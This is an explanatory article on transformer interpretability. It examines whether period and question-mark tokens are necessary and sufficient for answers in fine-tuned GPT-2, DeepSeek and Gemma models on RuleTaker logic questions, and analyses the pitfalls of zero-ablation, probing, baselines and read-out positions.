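# Where transformer language models store answer information: testing whether boundary tokens are necessary and sufficient

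## How a transformer carries a passage to its answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemma families. It processes text as a sequence of small units called tokens and, in the usual design, predicts the next one. To answer a question at the end of a short passage, the network has to combine words that are several places apart, which it does layer by layer. Between the first layer and the last, the information needed for the answer must be stored somewhere. One candidate is the punctuation mark that closes each sentence, since the sentence is complete by then.

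*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; Findings of EACL, March 2026) includes the prompt "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The correct answer, "True", requires both the fact in the first sentence and the rule in the second. Chauhan and colleagues tested how much of the information needed for the answer the periods and question mark carry. These tokens were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one layer of a DeepSeek model and no layer of a Gemma model.

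The location matters for reading a model's internal state, because a monitoring tool that looks at the wrong layer or token can miss information the model contains. It matters as much for editing that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes finding the right location as a standard first step before steering a model's behaviour or changing a fact it has stored.

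### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The units that a transformer works on are tokens. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a token can match a whole word or a smaller piece of one, and punctuation marks commonly have tokens of their own. If every word in the Harry prompt is a single token, the model receives thirteen of them:

Harry (1) is (2) tall (3) . (4) Tall (5) people (6) are (7) round (8) . (9) Is (10) Harry (11) round (12) ? (13)

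Each place in this sequence is a token position. A boundary token is a token that marks the end of a unit of text, such as a period, question mark, comma or newline. Here the boundary tokens are at positions 4, 9 and 13.

The model keeps a separate vector for every position, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one row per token. Both periods therefore start with the same row, and in GPT-2 they differ only by a second vector that the model adds to mark the position. At this stage position 4 contains nothing about Harry or height, so anything it later contains about them must come from other positions.

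GPT-2 small has twelve layers, 0 to 11. Each consists of an attention step followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Neither step overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Let $x_i$ be the vector that enters a layer at position $i$. Leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation, the layer computes

$$m_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad z_i = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i),$$

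and $z_i$ enters the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It equals the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added, and what one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer cancels it. The output $z_i$ is the activation at position $i$ in that layer. For the Harry prompt GPT-2 small produces 13 × 12 = 156 activations, and these are the places where the information could be.

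After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at one position, the read-out position, so everything the answer depends on has to reach that vector. The model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible output. In ordinary text generation, the possible outputs are all the tokens in the vocabulary, but the models that Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned choose among "True", "False" and "Unknown".

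### Attention

The MLP cannot bring it there, because it works on each position in isolation. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel and adds up their results. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content behind the label. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the head computes

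$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O .$$

The middle expression is the softmax function, which turns any row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix, and $d_k$ is the length of the keys. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because long keys might otherwise produce scores so large that the softmax gives almost no gradient to train on.

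For example, suppose that one head at the first period gives a score of 2 to "Harry", 0 to "is", 2 to "tall" and 0 to the period itself. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, exponentiating the scores gives 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 16.78, gives weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.06. The update at position 4 is then mostly a blend of the values from "Harry" and "tall". It adds information about both words to the period's vector, which previously had none.

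Attention weights determine only which tokens a head reads from. What the head moves depends on its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it moves are completely separable, so a large weight on a period doesn't prove that the period supplies anything useful. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive large weights but contribute little.

### What the causal mask allows

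In the sums above, the causal mask keeps $j$ from exceeding $i$. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance, so the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. In the matrix of weights, with one row for each reading position, every entry above the diagonal is therefore zero; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as lower triangular. The mask applies in every layer, so information cannot move from a later position to an earlier one, even across several layers.

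In the Harry prompt, therefore, the first period can draw only on "Harry is tall." Its activations are the same in every layer, whatever text follows. The second period can draw on both that sentence and the rule about tall people, so the model could already have inferred by then that Harry is round, but it could not yet have processed the question. The question mark can draw on the whole prompt.

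A boundary token could therefore gather information from its whole sentence, because it comes after every word in it. But the mask gives it access to very little that the word just before it lacks. The word "round" at position 8 can attend to every word that the second period can, and "round" at position 12 can attend to every word that the question mark can. The boundary token adds only the signal that the sentence has ended.

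The information does not have to pass through a period, either. A head at the question mark can read "tall" at position 3 and "round" at position 8 directly. The route through a period takes at least two layers, one to collect the sentence's information at the period and another to carry it onward, because every head in a layer reads the vectors as they stood when the layer began. The mask permits both routes, and a model may well use a mixture, so experiments are needed to find out which a trained model takes. The University of Oxford's *Do Punctuation Tokens Act as Sinks, Summaries, and Anchors in Transformers?*, an outline for a student project, treats the idea that punctuation holds compressed summaries of the preceding text as a hypothesis, alongside the rival idea that punctuation only absorbs attention.

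### Three meanings of "held"

When researchers say that information is held at a token, they may mean that it can be decoded there, that the model uses it there, or that it is enough by itself to produce the answer.

Decodability is the weakest of these claims. Researchers usually test it with a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's intermediate representations. A researcher might run many variants of the Harry prompt, some with a tall subject and some with a short one, record the activation at the first period in layer 3, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy on new prompts is evidence that the activation contains information about height.

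Probe accuracy needs careful interpretation. A sufficiently flexible probe can memorise its training data. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in work reviewed by Belinkov, proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe can also rely on something that merely accompanies the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category whose success may reflect the identity of the individual words. The same problem can arise at the first period of a prompt, where the causal mask blocks access to the rule and the question, which come later. If a probe there predicts the final answer better than chance, it must be exploiting a regularity in the data, for instance that prompts with tall subjects have "True" as their answer more often than not.

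The model uses the information at a token if its answer depends on that information, but a good deal of decodable information does not affect the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from models that gave a false one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed linguistic features, such as part of speech, from a model's activations and then measured its performance. Removing features that a probe could read with high accuracy did not always have a major effect.

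*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a numerical example of the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model answers. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for class 0 and class 1 be 0 and $Z - 2$, respectively. The second score is either −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model always answers "class 0" and is right half the time. Yet adding 2 to the second score always gives the correct label.

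Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Testing whether boundary tokens are sufficient therefore means observing what happens when the other tokens contribute nothing.

A toy model of the Harry prompt shows how all three can differ. After some middle layer, the activations at "tall" and at the first period both record that Harry is tall, the activation at the second period records the rule, and the activation at the question mark records the question. In the next layer, the heads at the question mark read from only two earlier positions, "tall" and the second period. The model then answers "True" if both the fact and the rule have reached the question mark and "Unknown" if either is missing.

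| Activation | What a probe can decode | Does the model use it? | Is it enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, middle layer | the fact | no | no |
| "tall", middle layer | the fact | yes | no |
| Second period, middle layer | the rule | yes | no |
| Question mark, next layer | fact, rule and question | yes | yes |

A probe at the first period would find the fact every time, but erasing the fact there would not change the answer. Erasing the rule at the second period changes the answer from "True" to "Unknown", so that period is necessary. It is not sufficient, because keeping only the second period would also produce "Unknown".

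Removal would also be misleading if the toy model had a backup. Suppose the heads read from the first period instead whenever "tall" held nothing. A researcher who erased only one of the two at a time would see the answer stay at "True" both times and might conclude that the model relies on neither. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after a removal does not establish that the model wasn't using the information.

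### What an intervention adds to a probe

A probe leaves the model as it is. The researcher collects activations, the model's part is over, and the accuracy that comes out belongs to a second classifier with its own training. Belinkov regards this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. A causal intervention works on the model itself. The researcher runs the prompt up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation at one or more token positions, and lets the remaining layers run on from the altered state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this in the notation of causal inference as a comparison between

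$$f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$, $h$ is the original activation and $\tilde h$ its replacement. Both outputs are the model's own, so a difference between them shows that something downstream responded to the change.

The replacement can be a vector of zeros, an average over other prompts, a noisy version of the original, or the activation from one other prompt. Zeros are the bluntest choice. Chauhan and colleagues intervene on the output of a whole layer, which is the sum of everything the position has accumulated in the residual stream, so setting it to zero erases all of that, including the original embedding. An activation from a prompt in which Harry is short instead supplies different information, and the researcher can check whether the answer changes to match.

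It is also possible to remove only what a probe has found. If a linear probe separates tall from short along a direction $w$, the researcher can subtract that direction and nothing else:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

Amnesic probing uses a probe to find a direction associated with a property, removes that direction from the model's representations, and reruns the model to test whether the answer depended on it. The inference is unreliable if the removal leaves traces of the property behind or removes other properties too.

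Unlike probes, interventions can disrupt the model being studied. Ferrando and colleagues point out that interventions that use zeros or noise can push a model away from its normal activations, so a wrong answer may reflect general disruption rather than the loss of a particular fact. A strong effect at one token also doesn't show how the model computes the answer. Barez and colleagues caution that the place where an intervention has the largest effect may account for only a fraction of the computation behind the behaviour.

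## Setting up the question task and the point where the answer is read

Researchers ablate a question-answering model, here by zeroing some of its activations, and measure its accuracy for each layer and set of tokens. An accuracy of 40% could mean that the model has lost all information about the answer or kept some, depending on how often each answer is correct in the test set. Before the first ablation, researchers have to decide which questions to ask, how to train the model, and which token to read the answer from, and work out what a model without any information would score.

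### The RuleTaker questions

Chauhan and colleagues used RuleTaker, a dataset that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built for *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to test whether transformers can apply rules written in English. A program randomly generates a small logical theory, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, and derives everything that follows from it. It then picks statements to ask about and uses a few templates to turn the theory and the statements into English sentences, such as "Tall people are round."

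The program also records each question's depth, the number of inference steps needed to answer it. A depth-0 question asks about a fact that the passage states outright. The Harry question has depth 1 because it takes one rule, and the dataset goes up to depth 5. An average over all depths can hide large differences in accuracy. When Clark and colleagues trained a model on depth-0 questions only, it scored 100% on new questions of that depth, 57.9% at depth 1 and 34.3% at depth 2. An ablation could likewise destroy inferences while leaving lookups intact, so it makes sense to report accuracy after ablation by depth.

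The original RuleTaker dataset has only two answers, True and False, because it uses a closed-world assumption: anything that doesn't follow from the passage counts as false. "Harry is blue" would be False after the Harry passage, but under an open-world assumption it would be Unknown, the third answer in Chauhan and colleagues' task. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides an open-world version of RuleTaker with equal numbers of all three answers. But Chauhan and colleagues cite only the original and don't report how common each answer was in their data.

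How the data is split into training and test sets also matters. One theory can have up to 24 questions, and Clark and colleagues kept all of them on the same side of the split. Chauhan and colleagues report an 80–20 split but do not say whether they did the same. If they split the questions individually, the model could have seen many of the test theories during training, and some of its answers might come from information memorised in its weights rather than anything stored at a token.

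*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) checked the official labels against a separate solver and found that around 1% did not match, so even a perfect reasoner might not reach 100% accuracy.

### Three models and two kinds of fine-tuning

Chauhan and colleagues first tried the models as they were, then with example questions in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning.

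| Model | Parameters | As released | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 27% | 32% | 96% | all weights |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 44% | 44% | 93% | LoRA |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 45% | 44% | 96% | LoRA |

If the three answers were equally common, guessing would score 33%. DeepSeek and Gemma did better than that, but examples in the prompt barely changed their scores. One possible explanation is that both models gave the same answer nearly every time, and it was correct for about 44% of the questions. The proportion of questions with each correct answer would confirm or rule this out.

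A model that performs at chance has no accuracy to lose, so some training on the task was unavoidable with models this small. In GPT-2, fine-tuning could change every weight. For the two larger models, Chauhan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

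$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number. (Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and $r = 8$, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 4,194,304, less than 1%. The correction can still change which tokens an attention head reads from, although it has less freedom to do so than full training has.

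Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may depend more on punctuation than the other two models because of its short context window, the maximum length of text it can process. But GPT-2 is also the only one of the three in which fine-tuning could change every weight, and this might also explain the difference. Fine-tuning GPT-2 again with LoRA and repeating the ablations would help to separate the two explanations.

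Fine-tuning may also create the pattern that the ablations then find. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token at every position, whereas training on a three-way label rewards only the final answer. In RuleTaker's templated text, nearly every sentence is short, contains a single fact or rule, and ends in a period. The period is therefore a reliable place to collect one complete statement, and GPT-2 could have learned to use it that way during fine-tuning even if it didn't before. Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reported that the model aggregates crucial information about rules and sentences at periods. They had also fine-tuned it on RuleTaker, so their result can't show whether GPT-2 learned this in pretraining or from the task.

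A less regular text would be a better test, such as ParaRules, a companion set to RuleTaker in which crowdworkers rephrased the templated sentences. One worker wrote "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue", which puts three facts before a single period. Clark and colleagues' best model trained only on templates scored 66% on such paraphrases, while a model also trained on paraphrases scored 98%, so a researcher would have to fine-tune on paraphrases before ablating anything.

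The starting weights also need to be identified. In their appendix, Chauhan and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as fine-tuned to write patent claims, but they link to OpenAI's original model. The difference could matter because a patent claim is by convention one long sentence with a single period at the end.

### Why the last layer gives a guaranteed result

No attention step follows the last layer, so the logits depend only on the activation there at the read-out position $r$. The model normalises this vector, $z_r$, and multiplies it by an output matrix:

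$$\text{logits} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{norm}(z_r) + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, which may be zero. A researcher who zeroes every activation in the last layer except $z_r$ leaves the logits exactly as they were. Zeroing $z_r$ itself turns them into $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{norm}(0) + b$, which doesn't depend on the prompt at all, so the model gives every prompt the same answer.

Let $A$ be the model's normal accuracy and $s$ the share of prompts for which that one fixed answer happens to be correct. The last layer then allows only two outcomes:

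| | Keep only the chosen tokens | Zero only the chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out position is among the chosen tokens | $A$ | $s$ |
| Read-out position is not among them | $s$ | $A$ |

For example, with $A$ = 96% and $s$ = 33%, the model would score 96% when a question mark at the read-out position is kept and 33% when it is zeroed. As long as $A$ is clearly higher than $s$, the chosen tokens are necessary in the last layer exactly when they are sufficient, whether or not they are punctuation. If every prompt ended in the word "please" and the researcher read the answer there, "please" would pass both tests, even if its only role in earlier layers was to receive the finished answer at the end.

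The guarantee holds only for the last layer. In earlier layers, later attention steps can still bring information from other positions to the read-out position, so passing both tests there is a finding about the model, but it doesn't necessarily show where the answer is stored.

### Where the answer was read

The natural place to read GPT-2's answer is the last token, because only that token can draw on the whole prompt. The model produces logits at every position, as the course notes *Generative Pre-Trained Transformers (GPT)* explain, but the next word comes from those at the last position. A tutorial on TOPBOTS uses the last token for classification for the same reason, and pads shorter prompts on the left so that the last position always holds a real token. Clark and colleagues instead read the answer from a marker at the start of the input, which worked because their main model, RoBERTa,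 has no causal mask.

If a prompt ends in a question mark, that is the last token unless an end-of-text marker or padding tokens follow it. Chauhan and colleagues take the answer with the highest logit but don't say which position the logits come from, so the read-out position is not established for any of the three models. The August 2025 version of their paper gives an address for the code, where readers could check the position.

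The results offer some indirect evidence of where the answer is read. In GPT-2's last layer, the question mark passed both tests by itself, so if the answer is read from a single position, that position must be the question mark. The result in the last of GPT-2's five layers then shows only where the answer was read, and the results in the other four still need explaining.

DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. Chauhan and colleagues report that punctuation was sufficient in its last layer but necessary only in its first, which couldn't happen if the model read the answer from a single position. Perhaps the model averaged the vectors at all positions before answering, so a few punctuation marks could be sufficient without being necessary. Or perhaps the fixed answer was correct so often that zeroing the punctuation hardly lowered the score. The tests may also have stopped before the last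 layer. Chauhan and colleagues give DeepSeek 24 layers in one passage and 22 in another, and if the tests stopped at layer 22 of 24, two attention steps still followed.

Anyone with access to the fine-tuned model can find the read-out position without looking at the code, by zeroing the positions of the last layer one at a time and comparing the logits with the originals. This takes thirteen runs for the Harry prompt. If the model reads from one position, the logits will change only in the run that zeroes that position. If it averages over positions, the logits will change in many runs.

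### Separating the read-out from the punctuation

One remedy is to add a neutral token after the question mark and fine-tune the model to answer there. The token should be the same in every prompt, so its embedding contains no information about the answer. It also shouldn't be a boundary token, so the word "Answer" would work but a newline or a colon would not. Keeping only the periods and the question mark in the last layer should then give the fixed answer, and zeroing them should change nothing. If the question mark still passes both tests a few layers earlier, the result can no longer be explained directly by the answer being read at the question mark.

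In the sufficiency test, the researcher must also choose whether to keep or zero the added token. If kept, it may already contain the answer from ordinary words. Zeroing it makes the test stricter, because later layers then have to rebuild its contents from the punctuation. Reporting both versions would show how much the result depends on this choice.

If retraining is impractical, a researcher can report the read-out token separately, giving results for the periods, the question mark, and both together. Chauhan and colleagues did this for GPT-2 but not for the other two models. Any count of layers in which punctuation is necessary and sufficient should also exclude the last layer.

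### Baselines to record

The first step is to count how often each label occurs, because this determines the score of a model that always gives the same answer. If 50% of the answers are True, 30% False and 20% Unknown, a model that always answers "True" scores 50% without using the prompt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the three labels, would be 33%, whichever answer it repeats. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of how models generalise to longer proofs, reports both class proportions and balanced accuracy. In one of its tasks, most training statements were true, but most of the test statements with longer proofs were false. Raw accuracy alone could easily hide this shift.

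Accuracy without intervention has to be measured on the same prompts as the ablations. The 93% and 96% in the table are accuracies on a held-out validation set. If a researcher runs ablations only on prompts that the model already answers correctly, as Chauhan and colleagues did when they swapped whole layers, accuracy without intervention is 100%.

The third baseline is accuracy with every position zeroed, measured separately for each layer. Zeroing every vector in a layer makes them identical, and they stay identical through the rest of the network because an average of equal values is the same whatever the attention weights. The model therefore gives the same answer to every prompt, but that answer can differ depending on which layer is zeroed. With the label shares above, the baseline might be 50% in layer 3 and 20% in layer 8. A partial ablation that scores 45% would then be below the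 baseline in layer 3 and far above it in layer 8.

The software can also affect this baseline. The standard versions of DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma have no constant terms in their layers, so zeros stay zeros. Unless the output step adds constants, all the logits are tied, and the recorded answer depends on how the program breaks ties. If the model can choose from its whole vocabulary, the fixed answer may not be one of the three labels, and accuracy is then 0%. *Boule or Baguette?* counts outputs without a label as wrong in its raw accuracy and also reports how often they occur.

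Another useful test is to run the intact model on prompts with the rules removed. *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers* (2023) did this with a RuleTaker variant that attaches probabilities to the rules, and the predictions were no better than random. On another dataset, RuleBERT, the model apparently learned to answer without the text of the rules. High accuracy can come from shortcuts even when the rules are present. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that BERT, an earlier transformer, used statistical features of the examples to score well on logic problems like those in its training data, without learning the correct reasoning. If GPT-2 did the same, zeroing a period might lower its accuracy by removing a statistical clue to the answer, even if the period never stored the fact in its sentence.

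## Zeroing activations to test necessity and sufficiency

After recording the baselines, the researcher can zero the activations at the boundary tokens to test whether those tokens are necessary, and zero the activations at all other tokens to test whether the boundary tokens are sufficient. Both tests are easy to run but harder to interpret, because a zeroed token still takes part in the computation and later layers can rebuild what the researcher erased.

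### The procedure

1. Choose a rule that picks out a set of positions $S$ in every prompt, such as "all periods and the question mark". In the Harry prompt this gives $S = \{4, 9, 13\}$.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and run the intact model on a prompt up to the end of that layer.
3. For the necessity test, set the activations at the positions in $S$ to zero. For the sufficiency test, set the activations at all other positions to zero.
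4. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations and record the label with the highest logit.
5. Do the same for every test prompt and compute the share of correct answers.
6. Repeat for every layer, starting each time from an intact run.

Each run therefore alters only one layer. For GPT-2 small, each of the two tests takes 12 passes through the test set and produces a curve of accuracy by layer.

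Both tests fit into one formula. Let $K$ be the set of positions that the researcher keeps. The altered activations are

$$\tilde z_i^{(\ell)}(K) = \begin{cases} z_i^{(\ell)} & \text{if } i \in K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the accuracy over $M$ prompts with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_M$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\ell(K) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max F_\ell\big(\tilde z^{(\ell)}(K)\big) = y_m\big],$$

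where $F_\ell$ stands for all the layers after $\ell$ and the output step, applied to prompt $m$. If $T$ is the set of all positions, then

$$S \text{ is necessary in layer } \ell \text{ if } \mathrm{Acc}_\ell(T \setminus S) \text{ is low,}$$
$$S \text{ is sufficient in layer } \ell \text{ if } \mathrm{Acc}_\ell(S) \text{ is high.}$$

The formulas define the same test on opposite sets of tokens. Zeroing the boundary tokens leaves only the words, so the boundary tokens are necessary exactly when the words are not sufficient.

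The set can also be a single position. *KVComm* (2025) removed or retained one token's hidden state at a time in two Llama 3-family models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In later layers, the last token affected accuracy most, as expected if the models' answers are computed from its hidden state.

### Four possible outcomes

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. They discuss experiments that swap in activations from a second prompt, but the same holds when activations are replaced with zeros. The two tests can therefore find that activations are only necessary, only sufficient, both, or neither.

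| Accuracy with $S$ zeroed | Accuracy with only $S$ kept | $S$ is | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | necessary and sufficient | $S$ has what the later layers need, and the other tokens cannot replace it |
| high | high | sufficient, not necessary | redundancy: the other tokens can also supply the answer |
| low | low | necessary, not sufficient | joint dependence: the later layers need $S$ and other tokens together |
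| high | low | neither | the other tokens can supply the answer without $S$ |

Redundancy could arise in the Harry prompt if the question mark had collected the fact and the rule while the words still held copies. Keeping only the boundary tokens would then preserve the answer. Zeroing them would also preserve it if later layers could move the copies to the read-out position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares this case to an OR gate, a circuit that switches on if either of its inputs is on.

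Joint dependence resembles an AND gate, which needs both inputs. In the toy model of the Harry prompt, for example, the question mark reads the rule from the second period and the fact from "tall". Zeroing the boundary tokens removes the rule, and keeping only the boundary tokens removes the fact.

The result applies to the whole set and may not apply to any one member. Chauhan and colleagues zero all the periods in a prompt together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't identify which period mattered. They test sufficiency as well as necessity because a necessity test can miss an important component when other parts of the network compensate for zeroing it, an effect known as self-repair.

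Sufficiency in one layer also doesn't mean that the other tokens are unnecessary in earlier layers. When a researcher keeps the boundary tokens' activations in layer 7, eight intact layers with access to every word have already produced them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring that neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, but only because the output already reflects both words and the head's copying. Likewise, sufficiency in layer 7 means that the needed information has reached the boundary tokens by the end of that layer.

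### A zeroed token is not a deleted token

In the sufficiency test, the prompt keeps all thirteen positions, but ten of them contain zeros. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model can answer from a prompt reduced to three punctuation marks. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero is not a special activation value for a model, and they generally prefer to insert activations from a second prompt.

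What a zero vector does in the next layer depends first on normalisation, which rescales each vector before attention reads it. Many recent models use RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $g$ is a learned list of scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A zero vector stays zero. If the matrices that produce keys and values add no constants of their own, the zeroed token's key and value are zero as well.

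The zero value means that the token contributes nothing to the sum. The zero key, however, gives a score of 0 with any query, and $e^0 = 1$, so the token still takes a share of the attention. Gong (2026), in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens*, shows what follows. If the other tokens' exponentiated scores add up to $Z$, adding one zero token multiplies each of their weights by $Z/(Z+1)$. With $n$ zeroed tokens the factor is $Z/(Z+n)$, and one head's update becomes

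$$\text{update}_{\text{zeroed}} = \frac{Z}{Z+n}\;\text{update}_{\text{deleted}}.$$

In the layer after the zeroing, a head at the question mark of the Harry prompt might give each of the three boundary tokens a score of 2. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39, these tokens contribute 22.2 to the softmax denominator, while the ten zeroed words contribute 1 each, or 10 in total. The boundary tokens therefore receive 22.2/32.2, or 69%, of the attention. If the researcher keeps only the question mark, it receives 7.4/19.4, or 38%. Deleting the other tokens instead of zeroing them would leave it with 100%.

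A word can receive more attention after it is zeroed than before. If the ten words had scores of −3 in the intact run, they contributed only about 0.5 to the softmax denominator, and the boundary tokens received 98% of the attention. Zeroing raises the words' scores to 0 and cuts the boundary tokens' share to 69%, so an intervention meant to remove the words also weakens the signal from the tokens under test.

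The effect grows with the length of the prompt. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a question mark with a score of 2 would receive only 7% of the attention if the researcher zeroed the other 99. RuleTaker passages can have up to 25 sentences, so a single token may fail the sufficiency test in a long passage even if it has all the information that later layers need. Reporting accuracy by prompt length would help reveal this.

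Masking tokens comes closer to deleting them than zeroing their activations does. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, an implementation of GPT-2, adds −10,000 to the attention scores of masked tokens. This makes their weights practically zero after the softmax, which a comment in the code describes as "effectively the same as removing these entirely". The usual mask covers every layer, so a researcher who wants to delete tokens after layer $\ell$ would have to apply it only in the layers that follow.

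### The same zeros have different effects in the three models

GPT-2 uses an older form of normalisation, LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. For a zero vector the fraction is zero and only $\beta$ remains. The attention step then multiplies $\beta$ by its key and value matrices and adds learned constants, or biases, so that every zeroed position has the same key and the same value:

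$$\bar k = W_K\,\beta + b_K, \qquad \bar v = W_V\,\beta + b_V .$$

These vectors don't depend on the prompt. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) uses the same property of LayerNorm in a proof about image models, where the constant contains no information about an erased token's content. Zeroing a token in GPT-2 therefore erases its content, but ten zeroed words become ten identical tokens that can attract attention and add $\bar v$ to any position that attends to them.

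How much attention they attract depends on the query. If $c$ is the score that a head gives to $\bar k$, then the zeroed tokens contribute $n e^c$ to the denominator, and the update is

$$\text{update}_{\text{zeroed}} = \rho\;\text{update}_{\text{deleted}} + (1-\rho)\,\bar v\,W_O, \qquad \rho = \frac{Z}{Z + n e^{c}} .$$

For the Harry prompt, again with scores of 2 on the kept tokens, the kept tokens' share $\rho$ would be:

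| Kept tokens | $c = -2$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods and question mark | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Question mark only | 82% | 38% | 8% |

In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, $c$ is always 0. In GPT-2, $c$ can differ across heads and queries, so one head might give the zeroed tokens almost no attention while another gives them most of its attention.

The published code and configurations show which of the two cases applies to each model. Hugging Face's *nanogpt / model.py*, a copy of a compact GPT-2 implementation, has a switch for biases in both the normalisation and the matrices, and a comment describes turning it on as "like GPT-2". Configuration files on Hugging Face for two other models, one built on DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and one on the first-generation Gemma 2B, specify RMSNorm and no attention biases. Hugging Face's *gemma-2-2b / config.json* has the same settings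 for the second generation.

| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Biases in queries, keys and values | yes | no | no | no |
| Key and value of a zeroed token | fixed, generally non-zero | zero | zero | zero |
| Number of layers | 12 | 24 | 18 | 26 |

The table has two columns for Gemma because Chauhan and colleagues name Gemma 2 but report no results beyond layer 17, which is the last layer of the first-generation model and well before the last layer of Gemma 2. Both models treat zeros the same way, so the uncertainty about which one they used affects only which layer is the last. Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't change the table, because in its usual form it alters matrices without adding biases, and any matrix times zero is zero.

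Chauhan and colleagues' table comparing the architectures lists GPT-2 as normalising after each step, but the code normalises before attention and before the MLP. If the table were right, a zero vector would enter attention without first passing through LayerNorm, and its key would be just $b_K$.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that developers dropped biases because large models worked well without them and leaving them out saves a little computation. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the bias adds 4,096 numbers to about 16.8 million. Dropping it also affects experiments like these, because a zeroed token then adds nothing to a reader's vector instead of a constant.

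Zeroing also affects position information differently across these models. GPT-2 adds a position vector once, before the first layer, so zeroing a later activation erases it along with everything else. DeepSeek and Gemma use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on their position. A zero key stays zero under any rotation, but once later layers write something at the zeroed position, rotating its key encodes the position again.

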